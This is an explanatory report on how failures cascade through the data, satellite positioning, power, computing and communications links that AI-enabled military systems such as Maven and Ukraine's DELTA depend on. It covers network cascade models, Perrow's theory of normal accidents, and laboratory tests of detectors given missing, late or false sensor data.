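# Cascading failure in AI-enabled military systems: data, positioning, power, computing and communications

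## What an AI-enabled military system needs in order to work

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, vehicle or piece of command software in which a trained model does work that people used to do, such as spotting a tank in video or steering a drone over the last part of its flight. Examples include drones, air defence batteries, and targeting and planning software. These systems need data, positioning and timing, electrical power, computing and communications. Each of these is a *dependency*, a service or input that a system needs in order to perform a function. Most of them also depend on one another, so the loss of one can start a *cascading failure*, in which the failure of one part causes others to fail.

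Engineers developed these ideas for civilian infrastructure. *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) cites the failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite in 1998 and California's long power crisis as cases in which trouble in one network spread to others. Armed forces now face a similar problem because they have moved so much of their work onto networked software. The US military used one such platform, Maven Smart System, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

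### One drone and its targeting software

Suppose a reconnaissance drone sends live video of a front line to a headquarters. In Maven, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, computer-vision models search the video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A staff member checks the label. The same software then compares the aircraft or guns within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and lets the user send the order. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

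Ukraine's version is a detection model called Avengers, which works inside the video-streaming module of DELTA, the battlefield platform of the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, according to the ministry's *12,000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports traffic of more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and says that the model detects 70% of enemy targets. The 70% figure is the ministry's own and comes without a false-alarm rate, which a commander would need just as much.

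Besides video, the software needs maps, the positions of friendly troops, records of known targets and other data. US Central Command's deployment of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Some of this data goes out of date without any sign. A building that housed a headquarters last year may hold a clinic today, and the roof will look the same from a drone. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives an example from air planning, in which software can find two free F-35s and two free pilots for a mission but lack the record of whether those pilots are currently qualified on the missile, because the squadron keeps that record.

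The detection model also needs training images that resemble the scenes it will be used on, because it is unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention classifiers trained on winter or European scenes that then had to find tanks in a desert, and classifiers trained on sharp images that receive only coarse ones in combat. Ukraine keeps adding frames to a training set of 5 million and retrains its model on them.

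*Satellite navigation* gives the drone its position and the time. The software can use the position and the camera's angle to put coordinates on whatever is in the yellow box, and the time to match the picture to a radar report from the same moment. *Defense Navigation Capabilities* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists this merging of intelligence among the military uses of positioning data, along with finding a location and planning a route. The main source is GPS, a set of 31 satellites about 12,550 miles up, whose signals are weak enough for smaller militaries to jam. A congressional task force warned in 2020 that GPS could be a *single point of failure* for the US military, meaning a part whose loss alone stops the function. The drone may have a *fallback*, which is whatever a system or its crew does when a dependency fails. Inertial sensors and a clock on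 board can keep updating the last good position, but their errors grow until an outside source corrects them.

Communications carry the video down and the operator's commands up. When that connection breaks, the drone has a *lost link*, and what it does next depends on how its makers programmed it. Communications networks themselves also depend on time signals from satellites, because transmitters that share a band have to keep in step. Meyer (2025), writing for the telecoms standards body ATIS in *ATIS Response to FCC Notice of Inquiry*, states that wired and wireless networks, including 4G and 5G, critically rely on positioning and timing systems, and that no single alternative can replace everything GPS supplies. ATIS was urging the US government to protect GPS, but the regulator it was addressing had already listed the synchronisation of cellular networks among the everyday uses of GPS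 in the FCC's *Notice of Inquiry* (2025). How much this matters to a given unit depends on whose network carries its traffic. DELTA runs on soldiers' phones, tablets and laptops, according to the Ukrainian government site Digital State, and a phone on a civilian network depends on satellite time because the network does.

The drone's battery is easier to provide than power for the masts, routers and headquarters, which run on the grid or on generators. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (Banerjee, Das and Sen, 2017) describes a loop in which routers and cell towers need the grid, and the systems that control power stations and substations need the communications network to deliver their commands. NTIA (2025), the US government's telecoms policy agency, points out that the grid also needs synchronised time.

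A model may run in a distant data centre, which needs a great deal of electricity, a cooling plant that also runs on electricity, and a reliable network connection. Or it may run on the vehicle or with the unit, which is called *onboard computing*. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes models that run on small, inexpensive chips and that developers can quickly retrain as conditions change. With onboard computing, a drone doesn't have to send data to a data centre and wait for the result. But the computing drains the drone's battery, and somebody has to load each new version of the model, so a unit that has been out of contact for a month will still be using the version it had when contact was lost.

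The drone's mission therefore depends on satellite time in at least three ways: through the receiver on the aircraft, the network that carries the video, and the grid that powers both the network and the data centre. Fitting the drone with inertial sensors in case GPS fails addresses only the first.

The links also differ in how soon their failure has an effect. *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Gillette, Fisher and colleagues, Argonne National Laboratory, United States) contrasts a water plant that can keep working through a short break in deliveries because it stocks plenty of chlorine with electric pumps, which a power cut affects immediately. A function's *holdover* is how long it continues after its dependency has failed. According to the paper, further protection may not be worth the cost if a failure does no harm in the first four hours and the decision-maker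 is highly confident of a repair within that time. For the drone, the backup battery in a radio mast can determine whether a power cut is a minor problem or stops the video.

### Rinaldi's four types

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted the links between infrastructures into four types, and a Penn State World Campus course page reprints their definitions. A physical link carries a material product, as when a railway brings coal to a power station. A cyber link carries information. A geographic link exists when infrastructures are close enough for one event to damage both. For example, an explosion can cut a power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge, even though neither affects the other. Logical links cover every other mechanism, which in practice mostly means human decisions. The researchers' example is cheap petrol, which congests highways by encouraging holidaymakers to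 drive.

Logical links are the easiest to leave out. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts class them as "human factors" and rarely include them in assessments. The Pentagon ran into one in 2026. Maven's language models had come from a single company, Anthropic. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliged Pentagon vendors to remove the models from their Pentagon work even though no equipment had failed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor.

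### Absent, late, degraded or false

The drone's video is absent when the link drops. It is late when the screen shows a truck at a crossroads it left two minutes ago. It is degraded when interference removes detail that the model needs, and false when the picture or its coordinates are wrong but look right. Evans, Petit and Joyce (2015) use computer security terms to make a similar distinction for data flows, in which data altered in transit lose integrity and data from the wrong sender lack authenticity. In satellite navigation, *jamming* drowns out the signal, leaving the receiver with nothing, and *spoofing* replaces the signal with a false one.

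Civil aviation shows why a false input can do more harm than an absent one. A pilot can see when GPS is lost, and the aircraft's inertial system can carry on without it for quite a long time. Under spoofing, the aircraft's systems may not detect anything and the cockpit may show no sign of a problem, according to an expert in Aviation Week's *Spoofing*. *GPS Interference*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, adds that pilots learn to trust their instruments. The effects can also persist after the spoofing ends, according to an FAA guide reproduced in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*. A working group whose findings appear on the site of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reported that the ground-proximity warning system does not operate correctly after spoofing, even when GPS has come back.

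A fallback starts only when a person or software detects a failure. In a *silent failure*, neither does, and the system keeps acting on wrong inputs without warning. GAO gives a military example in which spoofing leads a unit to move or fire in an unintended direction. AI can make detection harder still. Classifiers sometimes report a wrong label with high confidence, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and headquarters staff who assume that the software has already cross-checked everything may do less checking themselves.

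A false input is not always worse than a missing one, because its danger depends on how well the rest of the system can detect it. A false position may do no harm if an independent sensor contradicts it, whereas a drone that loses its only means of navigation may crash within minutes.

### Cascade, common cause and overload

Imagine a log in which GPS, the phone network and the drone's video all fail within the same ten minutes. It fits several explanations.

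Teaching material from Columbia University describes a short cascade in which a power cut stops a router, and without the router the controller of the power grid no longer receives data about the grid.

A *common-cause failure* may also occur, in which several parts, often a main system and its backup, fail from one shared cause. GAO reports a Ukrainian military official's statement that Russia jammed both GPS and cellular communications in eastern Ukraine. When cellular communications are jammed, phones fail even if their network still has the right time.

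Or it may record an overload, in which a part fails because the demand on it exceeds its capacity. If one of two radio relays goes down and every drone sends its video through the other, the second relay can choke although its power and timing are fine. Here the overload is a step in a cascade, but it can also begin with all the equipment intact, when too many drones go up at once. (Mathematical models of load deal with this case.)

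What is worth buying depends on why the failure happened. A better clock in the mast stops a GPS failure from spreading to the phone network, but it doesn't prevent jamming of the phones themselves. A second relay protects against overload only if it can carry the whole load alone. Gillette and colleagues describe another pattern, the escalating failure, in which one disruption prolongs another that began independently, as when a blocked road keeps the repair crew from reaching a burst pipe.

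### Mission performance and human control

Failures of this kind can damage mission performance, human control, or both. *Mission performance* is how well the system achieves its task, measured against a stated standard. *Human control* is a responsible person's ability to understand, approve, change and stop a system's action in time.

In one common use of Ukraine's models, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course over the final stage. If the link breaks during that stage, the drone can still hit the target and complete the mission, but nobody can call it off if the target turns out to be an ambulance. In the reverse case, a headquarters loses its video, notices the loss and holds fire. The mission fails, but the staff keep full authority over every weapon.

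The definition of control above includes understanding, so false information can cause a loss of control even when every link works and the officer has plenty of time to refuse a strike. If the coordinates are false, the officer approves a strike on one place and the weapon will hit another, without anyone in the room noticing the error.

Staffing levels affect both mission performance and control when software fails. CSIS reports that, in exercises with Maven, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. The ratio is rough because it compares an exercise with a war. Still, if the software stops, 20 people cannot do by hand what 2,000 did. They can slow down, which reduces mission performance, or keep up the pace and check less, which reduces control. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that relying on such software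 could leave militaries less resilient when it fails.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical models can show that a given structure of links can spread a failure, and roughly the threshold at which the failure would cascade. They provide little evidence of how often this happens in a real headquarters. Banerjee and colleagues point out that some well-known models treat power plants and substations as interchangeable, and assume that a group of nodes works as long as it stays connected, even if it has too little generating capacity.

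Laboratory tests can isolate a cause, because researchers can give an AI model the same task with correct inputs and with one input missing or false, then compare the results. The comparison covers only that model and task. Planned power cuts and drone trials use real equipment and crews, but the organisers choose what to switch off and usually warn people first. Accident investigations reconstruct a single chain of events in detail, but because they begin after something has gone wrong, they don't show how often the same fault occurred without causing harm.

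Wartime events are the only direct evidence of what a determined opponent does to these systems, but they are also the hardest to verify because both sides have reasons to hide their losses and exaggerate their successes. Official audits can establish whether an organisation has a backup and has tested it, but not whether the backup would work under attack. A *risk profile* is a structured record of what can go wrong with a system, how likely and how serious each failure is, and the evidence for those judgements. It has to draw on all these kinds of evidence, and its estimates mean little unless readers can see which kind supports each one.

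## Mathematical models of how failure spreads

A cascade model represents a military unit as a network. Each radio, generator, computer or headquarters is a node, and the connections between them are links. The modeller removes some nodes, applies a rule for which other nodes fail as a result, and repeats the rule until no more nodes fail. The rule may make nodes fail when they are overloaded, when they lose something they depend on, or in either case.

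Physicists built many of these models to find out which mechanisms are possible. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) warns that the models don't give the precise predictions an engineer would want for a particular system.

### Four radio relays

In a simple example, four radio relays carry a unit's drone video. Each has a capacity of 100 streams and carries 80. When one fails, its streams divide equally among the other three, which must now carry about 106.7 each. That exceeds their capacity, so they fail too, and the unit loses all its video. If each relay had been carrying 70 streams, the other three would have had to carry about 93.3 each and would have kept working.

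Suppose n relays each carry a load L and have a capacity C. If one fails and the others share its load equally, each of the n − 1 survivors carries nL/(n − 1). They survive if this is no more than C, so L/C can be at most (n − 1)/n. Two relays can therefore run at up to 50% of capacity and still survive one loss, four at up to 75%, and ten at up to 90%.

For m losses the limit is (n − m)/n. The four relays that were safe at 70 would fail after a second loss, because the remaining two would have to carry 140 each. An opponent who has found one relay will probably look for the next. The load can also be human attention, as when one crew supervises several drone boats.

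The collapse at 80 also depends on what the relays do with the excess. Together they carry 320 streams, but three relays have room for only 300. If those three turned away 20 streams, the other 300 would get through. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026) gives a general condition for when the surviving nodes can take over the whole load after several simultaneous failures, and works out the smallest load that must go unserved when they can't.

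Whether the failure spreads also depends on how the remaining relays divide the load. Suppose three relays, each with a capacity of 100, are carrying 60, 80 and 90 when a fourth, carrying 60, fails. Together they have room for 70 more, but equal shares of 20 would push the busiest relay to 110, and it would fail too. Shares in proportion to spare capacity would leave the three at about 94, 97 and 99.

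Who chooses which streams to drop affects human control. If nobody has ranked them in advance, the software may drop the one an officer is using to check a target.

A network can lose one node in four without collapsing. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) simulates four drones collecting data from clusters of sensors, one of which drops out halfway through. The other three drones take over its clusters, and the average age of the data rises about 30%, from 2.93 to 3.82. However, the simulated planning software is notified of the loss immediately, whereas a real headquarters may need several minutes to work out which drone is gone.

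### Overload in larger networks

In a larger network, the traffic of a failed node takes new routes, which may run through nodes several steps away. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, introduced a widely used model of this. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Its capacity is

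capacity = (1 + tolerance) × initial load,

so the tolerance is the spare capacity as a share of the initial load. Relays that carry 80 out of 100 have a tolerance of 0.25, and four relays need at least 0.33 to survive one loss. (Their equal sharing is a simplification that the shortest-path rule doesn't make.)

Motter and Lai removed one node, recalculated every path, removed the nodes whose load now exceeded their capacity, and repeated this until no more failed. They began with networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links and most had few. Removing a random node usually did little harm. When every node could carry 20% more than its normal load (a tolerance of 0.2), removing one of the nodes with the highest load shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even at a tolerance of 1, such a removal shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%.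 Networks in which every node had exactly three links suffered no cascades, even at a tolerance of 0.05.

In the model, the loss of one high-load node on a map of the western US power grid cut the largest connected part to less than half its original size, even at a tolerance of 1. On a map of the internet, one such loss could disconnect more than 20% of the nodes at tolerances up to 0.4. Both maps showed real networks, but the loads came from the shortest-path rule. Electricity doesn't follow shortest paths, and a drone crew doesn't send equal amounts of traffic to every other user of a military network.

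The finding that average spare capacity is a poor guide to safety probably does apply to military networks. When most of the video passes through one router at headquarters, safety depends on whether the routes around that router could carry its traffic if it failed.

### Two networks that need each other

An overload can start a cascade within a single network. The power grid and the communications network, however, each need the other, and Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010, modelled a pair of this kind. Call the networks A and B. They have the same number of nodes, and each node in A depends on one randomly chosen partner in B, which depends on it in return. A node works only if its partner works and if it is still connected to the largest cluster in its own network. The failure then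 unfolds as follows:

1. Remove a random share of the nodes in A. Their partners in B fail.
2. Find the largest connected cluster in A. The nodes outside it fail, and so do their partners in B.
3. Find the largest connected cluster among the remaining nodes in B. The nodes outside it fail, and so do their partners in A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more nodes fail.

Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, apply the rule to a map of Italy. One power station fails and four servers lose their electricity. Three more servers lose their connection to the rest, their power stations shut down, and the damage eventually covers more than half of the system. This model run doesn't reconstruct the Italian blackout of September 2003, because the modellers linked each server to the nearest power station.

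The threshold for collapse follows from a short equation. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial removal, k the average number of links per node, and P the share of all nodes still working at the end. In a single random network, a node is working at the end if it survived the removal and at least one of its links leads to the working cluster. The chance that none of them does is e^(−kP), so

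P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

When P is small, the right-hand side is close to pkP, so a working cluster can exist only if pk is greater than 1. The critical surviving fraction is therefore 1/k, and the working cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as p falls towards this value.

In the coupled pair, a node needs a link to the working cluster in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other network. Both have to succeed, so the bracket is squared:

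P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

When P is small, the right-hand side is now close to pk²P², which is much smaller than P. A small working cluster can't sustain itself, so the pair either keeps a large one or loses everything. The large cluster disappears when p falls below 2.4554/k, and just before that point it still contains 1.2564/k of the original nodes. (The abstract of the 2009 version prints the first constant as 2.445, but the equations give 2.4554.) With an average of four links per node, the formulas give these results:

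| | Single network | Two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical surviving fraction | 0.25 | 0.614 |
| Share of nodes it can lose before it collapses | 75% | 38.6% |
| Share still working just before the collapse | close to 0% | 31.4% |
| Share still working after a loss of 38% | 55% | 37% |
| Share still working after a loss of 40% | 53% | 0% |

The collapse is abrupt. Between the last two rows, losing two more nodes in every hundred destroys the coupled pair but hardly affects the single network.

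Someone watching the failure might get little warning. In simulations with 128,000 nodes per network, close to the threshold, the share of nodes still working stayed almost level through many rounds and then dropped to zero. Valdez and colleagues suggest that a few repairs during the slow phase might stop the cascade, though staff would first have to realise they were in it.

Coupling also reverses the familiar design advice that a few highly connected hubs protect a network against random failures. Hubs help a single network because most failures hit minor nodes. In the coupled model, the more the number of links varies from node to node, the more fragile the pair of networks becomes, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network. A brigade's main router is similarly vulnerable if it depends on one small generator.

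Backups can make the collapse gradual instead of abrupt. Havlin and colleagues describe a version of the model in which only some of the nodes depend on the other network, as when emergency power protects some of the servers. The collapse was abrupt when 80% of the nodes were dependent, but gradual, as in a single network, when 10% were. A generator that keeps one communications site running therefore also reduces the chance that a failure elsewhere in the grid brings down the whole network.

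### Counting sensor-to-weapon chains

The share of nodes still working is a crude measure of a fighting force, because a commander needs to know whether a sighting can still reach a weapon. *Robustness of double-layer group-dependent combat network with cascading failure* (Yu, Xiao and Cui, 2022) presents a model that measures this. Yu and Xiao work at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan, China.

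Their model has 150 combat nodes: 50 that gather intelligence, 40 that process it, 30 that make decisions and 30 that attack. Each combat node depends on five nodes in a second network of 100 communications nodes, which don't depend on the combat nodes. The researchers used three standard methods for generating artificial networks and ran each one 300 times to reduce the effect of chance.

A combat node fails when the share of its supports that it has lost exceeds a set limit, normally 0.8. Losing four of its five supports only reaches that limit, so a node fails for lack of support only when it loses all five. It also fails if it loses its connection to the largest cluster, and it can fail from overload. When a node fails, its load passes to other nodes. A combat node's load passes only to combat nodes of the same type, so a lost sensor adds to the work of other sensors. A node that is over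 capacity by up to 30% may fail, with a probability that rises with the excess, and beyond 30% it always fails.

The researchers then counted the chains that run from a sensor through processing and decision to a weapon, with a communications node at every step. They included seven patterns, some of which have two sensors or two command posts working together. Their score combines the share of chains that remain with the relative size of the largest connected cluster in the whole system:

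score = √(share of chains remaining × relative size of the largest cluster).

If a quarter of the chains remain and the largest cluster has 64% of its original size, the score is √(0.25 × 0.64), or 0.4. Because the two shares are multiplied, the score is zero when no chains remain.

When the score first reached zero, the largest connected part of the communications network was still more than half its original size. Most of the radios could still communicate with one another, but no sighting could reach a weapon. A headquarters that judges its condition by a display of working communications links could therefore believe it was in fair shape after losing the ability to fight.

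Deliberate attacks on the best-connected nodes did more damage than random ones. Extra capacity helped in the combat nodes but made almost no difference in the communications nodes. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the communications network's role, which is only to pass messages on. The default limit of 0.8 probably contributes as well, because a combat node that can keep working with one support out of five gains little from stronger supports. Lowering the limit made the system more fragile. These results do not show that a real army can safely spend less on radios.

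Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't change during the fighting and that secrecy kept them from using data on real networks. Their score also omits attacks that continue after human control is lost. All seven patterns include a decision node, so losing command counts as losing the attack, and the model has no chain for a drone that completes its final approach after losing its link.

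### Air defence networks and drone swarms

*Interlayer Coupling Strategy for Two-Layer Interdependent Command-and-Control Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method for choosing the dependencies in a command network. It simulates an air defence force in which sensors and weapons form one layer and command posts the other. The method pairs nodes across the layers according to how much information passes through them and how well their roles fit together. Under random attack, it raised the node survival rate by 50% compared with random pairing, but raised the share of working chains from sensor to weapon by only 19.4%. As in the Wuhan model, counting the surviving nodes gives too favourable a picture. The figures for each unit come from the researchers' scenario, not from real equipment.

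Several drones in a swarm can fail from a common cause. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) simulates 30 drones that have to keep an area covered. At first, each drone has a 1% chance of failing at each time step, independently of the others. Later, the failures become correlated, and the locations of earlier losses show where the risk is higher.

If drones fail independently, the swarm loses three or more of its 30 drones in the same step about once in 300 steps. Now suppose that a single cause, such as a jammer, has a 1% chance per step of disabling all 30 together. Each drone's own risk is still 1% per step, but the whole swarm is disabled about once in 100 steps. A reliability figure measured on single drones would be the same in both cases.

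*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) simulates a swarm in which drones receive no notice when one of them is destroyed. Each drone has a copy of the formation it must help fill, and at every step it receives messages only from drones within radio range. It has to infer a loss when messages stop arriving. Outside the simulation, messages can also stop because something is blocking a healthy drone's radio, and the other drones might then fill a place that is already occupied.

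This research is still young. In *Tipping Dynamics and Critical Recovery in Interdependent UAV Swarm Networks*, Wang and Lu (2025) find that current work describes the interactions between layers poorly and neglects how a swarm recovers. In *Cascading failure modeling and survivability analysis of weak-communication underwater unmanned swarm networks*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues object that existing cascade models deal mainly with power grids and traffic. Underwater drones drift with the current and communicate over unstable acoustic channels, so their network changes shape even when nothing has failed.

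### Tight coupling and the people who run the system

Long before these models, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents. He developed the argument after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Such systems combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex if parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see. A system is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. Complex interactions allow several small faults to combine in a way that operators don't understand, and tight coupling allows the result to spread before they can work it out. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, not because they happen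 often.

He also thought that no way of organising the staff would solve the problem. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires them to obey a central plan immediately, and an organisation can't fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help either, since each one adds parts that can interact.

AI-enabled targeting has moved in the direction that worried Perrow. When staff moved detections between systems by hand, each handover gave someone a chance to notice an odd coordinate. Connecting the systems removes both the delay and that chance. A language model or an image classifier also adds interactions that its operators can't inspect.

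The main reply came from researchers at Berkeley who studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts (1987) described flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where jets land on a crowded deck and much of the crew is new each year. They reported that the crews train constantly, several people watch each landing, and in busy periods authority shifts from the senior officer to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck may halt operations if they see a danger. The crews therefore combine central rules with local initiative, which Perrow had thought impossible to sustain.

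In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's account better, including some in which safety measures had created danger. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow gave no accident rate that a good safety record could refute, and the Berkeley group chose to study organisations that already had good records.

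How well the Berkeley findings apply to AI-enabled systems depends largely on whether the conditions on the carrier deck can exist elsewhere. A deck crew repeats the same task many times a day and can see when a landing goes wrong. A targeting cell may receive a new version of its model every few weeks, and if the coordinates are false, it may never learn that it hit the wrong building. The findings therefore offer more hope for obvious failures, such as a dead link, than for silent ones.

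### How well the models match real networks

None of these models includes people who notice a problem and respond to it. In the relay example, a signaller who saw the load rising could prevent the cascade by telling a few drone crews to stop sending video. People can also make matters worse, for instance if every crew switches to the same backup channel at once. Leaving people out could therefore bias the results in either direction.

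Small modelling choices can also change the results. Valdez and colleagues compare power-grid models that remove overloaded lines in different ways. When a model removes one line at a time and then recalculates the currents, it produces blackouts of all sizes, with larger ones progressively rarer, which roughly matches the records of real blackouts. When it removes all the overloaded lines at once, the blackout sizes fall into two separate groups. Modellers can check such results against power companies' long records, but they have no comparable public record of cascades in military command networks.

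The sharp thresholds also apply only to very large networks. Buldyrev and colleagues show that a finite network may either survive or collapse over a range of losses, and that the width of this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes. The range is about 23 times as wide for a force of 250 nodes as for one of 128,000. A brigade's planners therefore can't use the formula for the coupled pair to conclude that the brigade would survive a loss of 38% but collapse at 40%.

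In the models of Motter and Lai, of Buldyrev and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, a node either works or has failed, so they leave out silent failure. They also don't track elapsed time, so they can't represent a battery that keeps a radio mast running for four hours. Functional dependency network analysis, a method from systems engineering, at least allows a function to degrade partially.

Banerjee and colleagues describe a model with more engineering detail, which combined Italy's high-voltage grid with the network linking its universities and research institutions. The modellers calculated the flow of power after each failure, and a communications node stayed on only if its power supply remained above 75% of normal. In the model, a few failed power lines could completely disconnect the communications network. But the grid didn't depend on communications, so the model couldn't show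 a failure spreading from the communications network to the grid.

Banerjee and colleagues propose writing each dependency as a combination of "and" and "or". A command post might need electricity and a data link, with the electricity coming from the grid or a generator and the data from a cable or a radio. This notation can represent a connection to another network as a strength. Joining the grid gives a post with its own generator a second source of electricity, but it makes a post without one dependent on the grid.

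In *Study on Cascading Failure and Elasticity of UAV Swarm Communication Network*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) report that a network of coupled layers performed better than a single layer in a simulated reconnaissance swarm, because the load of failed nodes could pass from one layer to another. They attribute the improvement to the links between layers, not to local backups, so the evidence for backups such as generators comes from the separate results for partly dependent networks. They also removed nodes at random, and the networks that Motter and Lai studied coped well with random losses but not with the targeted loss of one of their busiest nodes.

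## Laboratory tests of AI models given missing, late or false data

Laboratory tests that compare an AI model's scores on good and bad inputs can reveal silent failures, which most network models leave out. An AI model given false data still returns an answer in the usual form, so the failure is visible only when the scores are compared.

In *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, Holland Michel argues that developers struggle to collect data that represents war, because war is harsh and changeable and the people in it try to deceive each other. A system may therefore do worse in the field than in testing, and some of its failures are certain to happen but impossible to predict. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* repeats his example of a speck of dust on a sensor, which in a particular light could lead an algorithm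 to classify a civilian object as military. Holland Michel's report analyses the causes and legal consequences of such failures, and later experiments measure how large the failures are.

### From the sensor to the recommendation

A drone's visible-light camera loses detail in low light and fast motion, while its thermal camera may blur or saturate when the aircraft turns sharply, according to *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026). Preprocessing software then resizes the images, adjusts their contrast and matches them by time with data from other sensors. If one camera has failed, this software typically substitutes a blank image to give the model the number of inputs it requires, according to *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), so the model receives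 false data in place of the missing data.

The model draws boxes around objects in the picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, and command software turns the track into a recommendation, such as which gun should fire. The tracker can continue a track briefly after detections stop, which bridges a short dropout but also prolongs a false position.

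Software or staff can catch the fault at any stage, but it is harder to catch at later stages. A light meter can show that the scene is too dark for the camera, and a timestamp can show that a frame is old. The tracker can reject a truck that seems to jump 200 metres between frames. By the time the system makes a recommendation, little more than a label and coordinates may remain, so an officer has to check them against an independent report.

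A high confidence score doesn't show that the input was good. In a common design, the classifier gives each class it knows a raw score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. With raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car, the tank's share is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 94%.

If the scores are −6, −9 and −10, which suggest a poor match with all three, the tank's share is again 94%, because only the differences between the scores matter. The model can therefore classify a combine harvester as a tank with high confidence.

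Many detectors score each possible object separately and discard everything below a fixed threshold. Bad input can push every score below that threshold, and the detector then outputs no detections, just as it would for an empty field.

### Losing one of two cameras

Zhao and colleagues tested detectors that combine a visible and a thermal camera, using street scenes as a civilian stand-in for drone footage. They scored each detector from 0 to 100, with missed objects and false detections both lowering the score. When they removed one image at random from every pair, the score of a detector called CAFF-DINO fell from 85.5 to 42.8. A standard detector designed for one camera did far better, scoring 70.9 on visible images and 80.6 on thermal ones.

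The researchers' own model fell only from 87.0 to 76.0. They had also removed images during its training, and it combines only the data available to it. A good single-camera detector would score about 76.0, so the model lost little more than the benefit of the second camera.

Partly degrading an input can do much less harm than losing it entirely. In *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), blurring the visible image lowered a drone detector's score from 88.02 to 87.02, and blurring the thermal image lowered it to 82.71. A blurred image, unlike a blank one, still shows roughly where the drone is.

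Which sensor fails also matters. *Integrated Multimodal AI System for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning, Object Sensing, and Damage Analysis* (2026) compares thermal and visible-light cameras on 40 video sequences of flying drones. The average detection rate was 91.8% for thermal, 44.2% for visible light and 94.2% for both together. Losing the visible-light camera would therefore lower the rate by 2.4 percentage points, and losing the thermal one would lower it by 50. An inventory that lists the two cameras as main system and backup would not show this difference.

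### Data that arrive late

Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, studied delay at Zoox, a company that develops self-driving vehicles. Their model combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They delayed the camera by a tenth of a second and measured recall, the share of real objects that the model finds:

| | Pedestrians found | Cars found |
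|---|---|---|
| Camera on time | 37.6% | 74.5% |
| Camera 0.1 seconds late | 5.7% | 45.6% |
| Camera 0.1 seconds late, model trained on some late data | 34.4% | 73.7% |
| Camera data removed | 37.5% | 69.6% |

For pedestrians, a late camera was much worse than no camera. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second, so the laser points no longer line up with the picture, and a pedestrian is narrower than the error. (Removing the lidar did much more damage than removing the camera, so switching off a late sensor is not always the better choice.)

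Every version of the model also received the time difference between the camera and each laser or radar point, which it needed to recognise the delay. It made little use of this information until the researchers included late data in its training. About one late example for every 80 normal ones was enough. When one in five examples was late, performance began to fall even when all the sensors were on time.

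A military system that matches pictures with radar reports by time could suffer the same fault even if none of its equipment is slow. If two clocks lose satellite time and drift apart, the software will combine pictures and radar reports from different moments.

Data from other vehicles can arrive even later. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes a method for combining what several vehicles see. The method handled delays of up to three time steps but was much less accurate at seven. By then, objects had moved behind others or left the scene, and software can't correct for that by shifting their positions.

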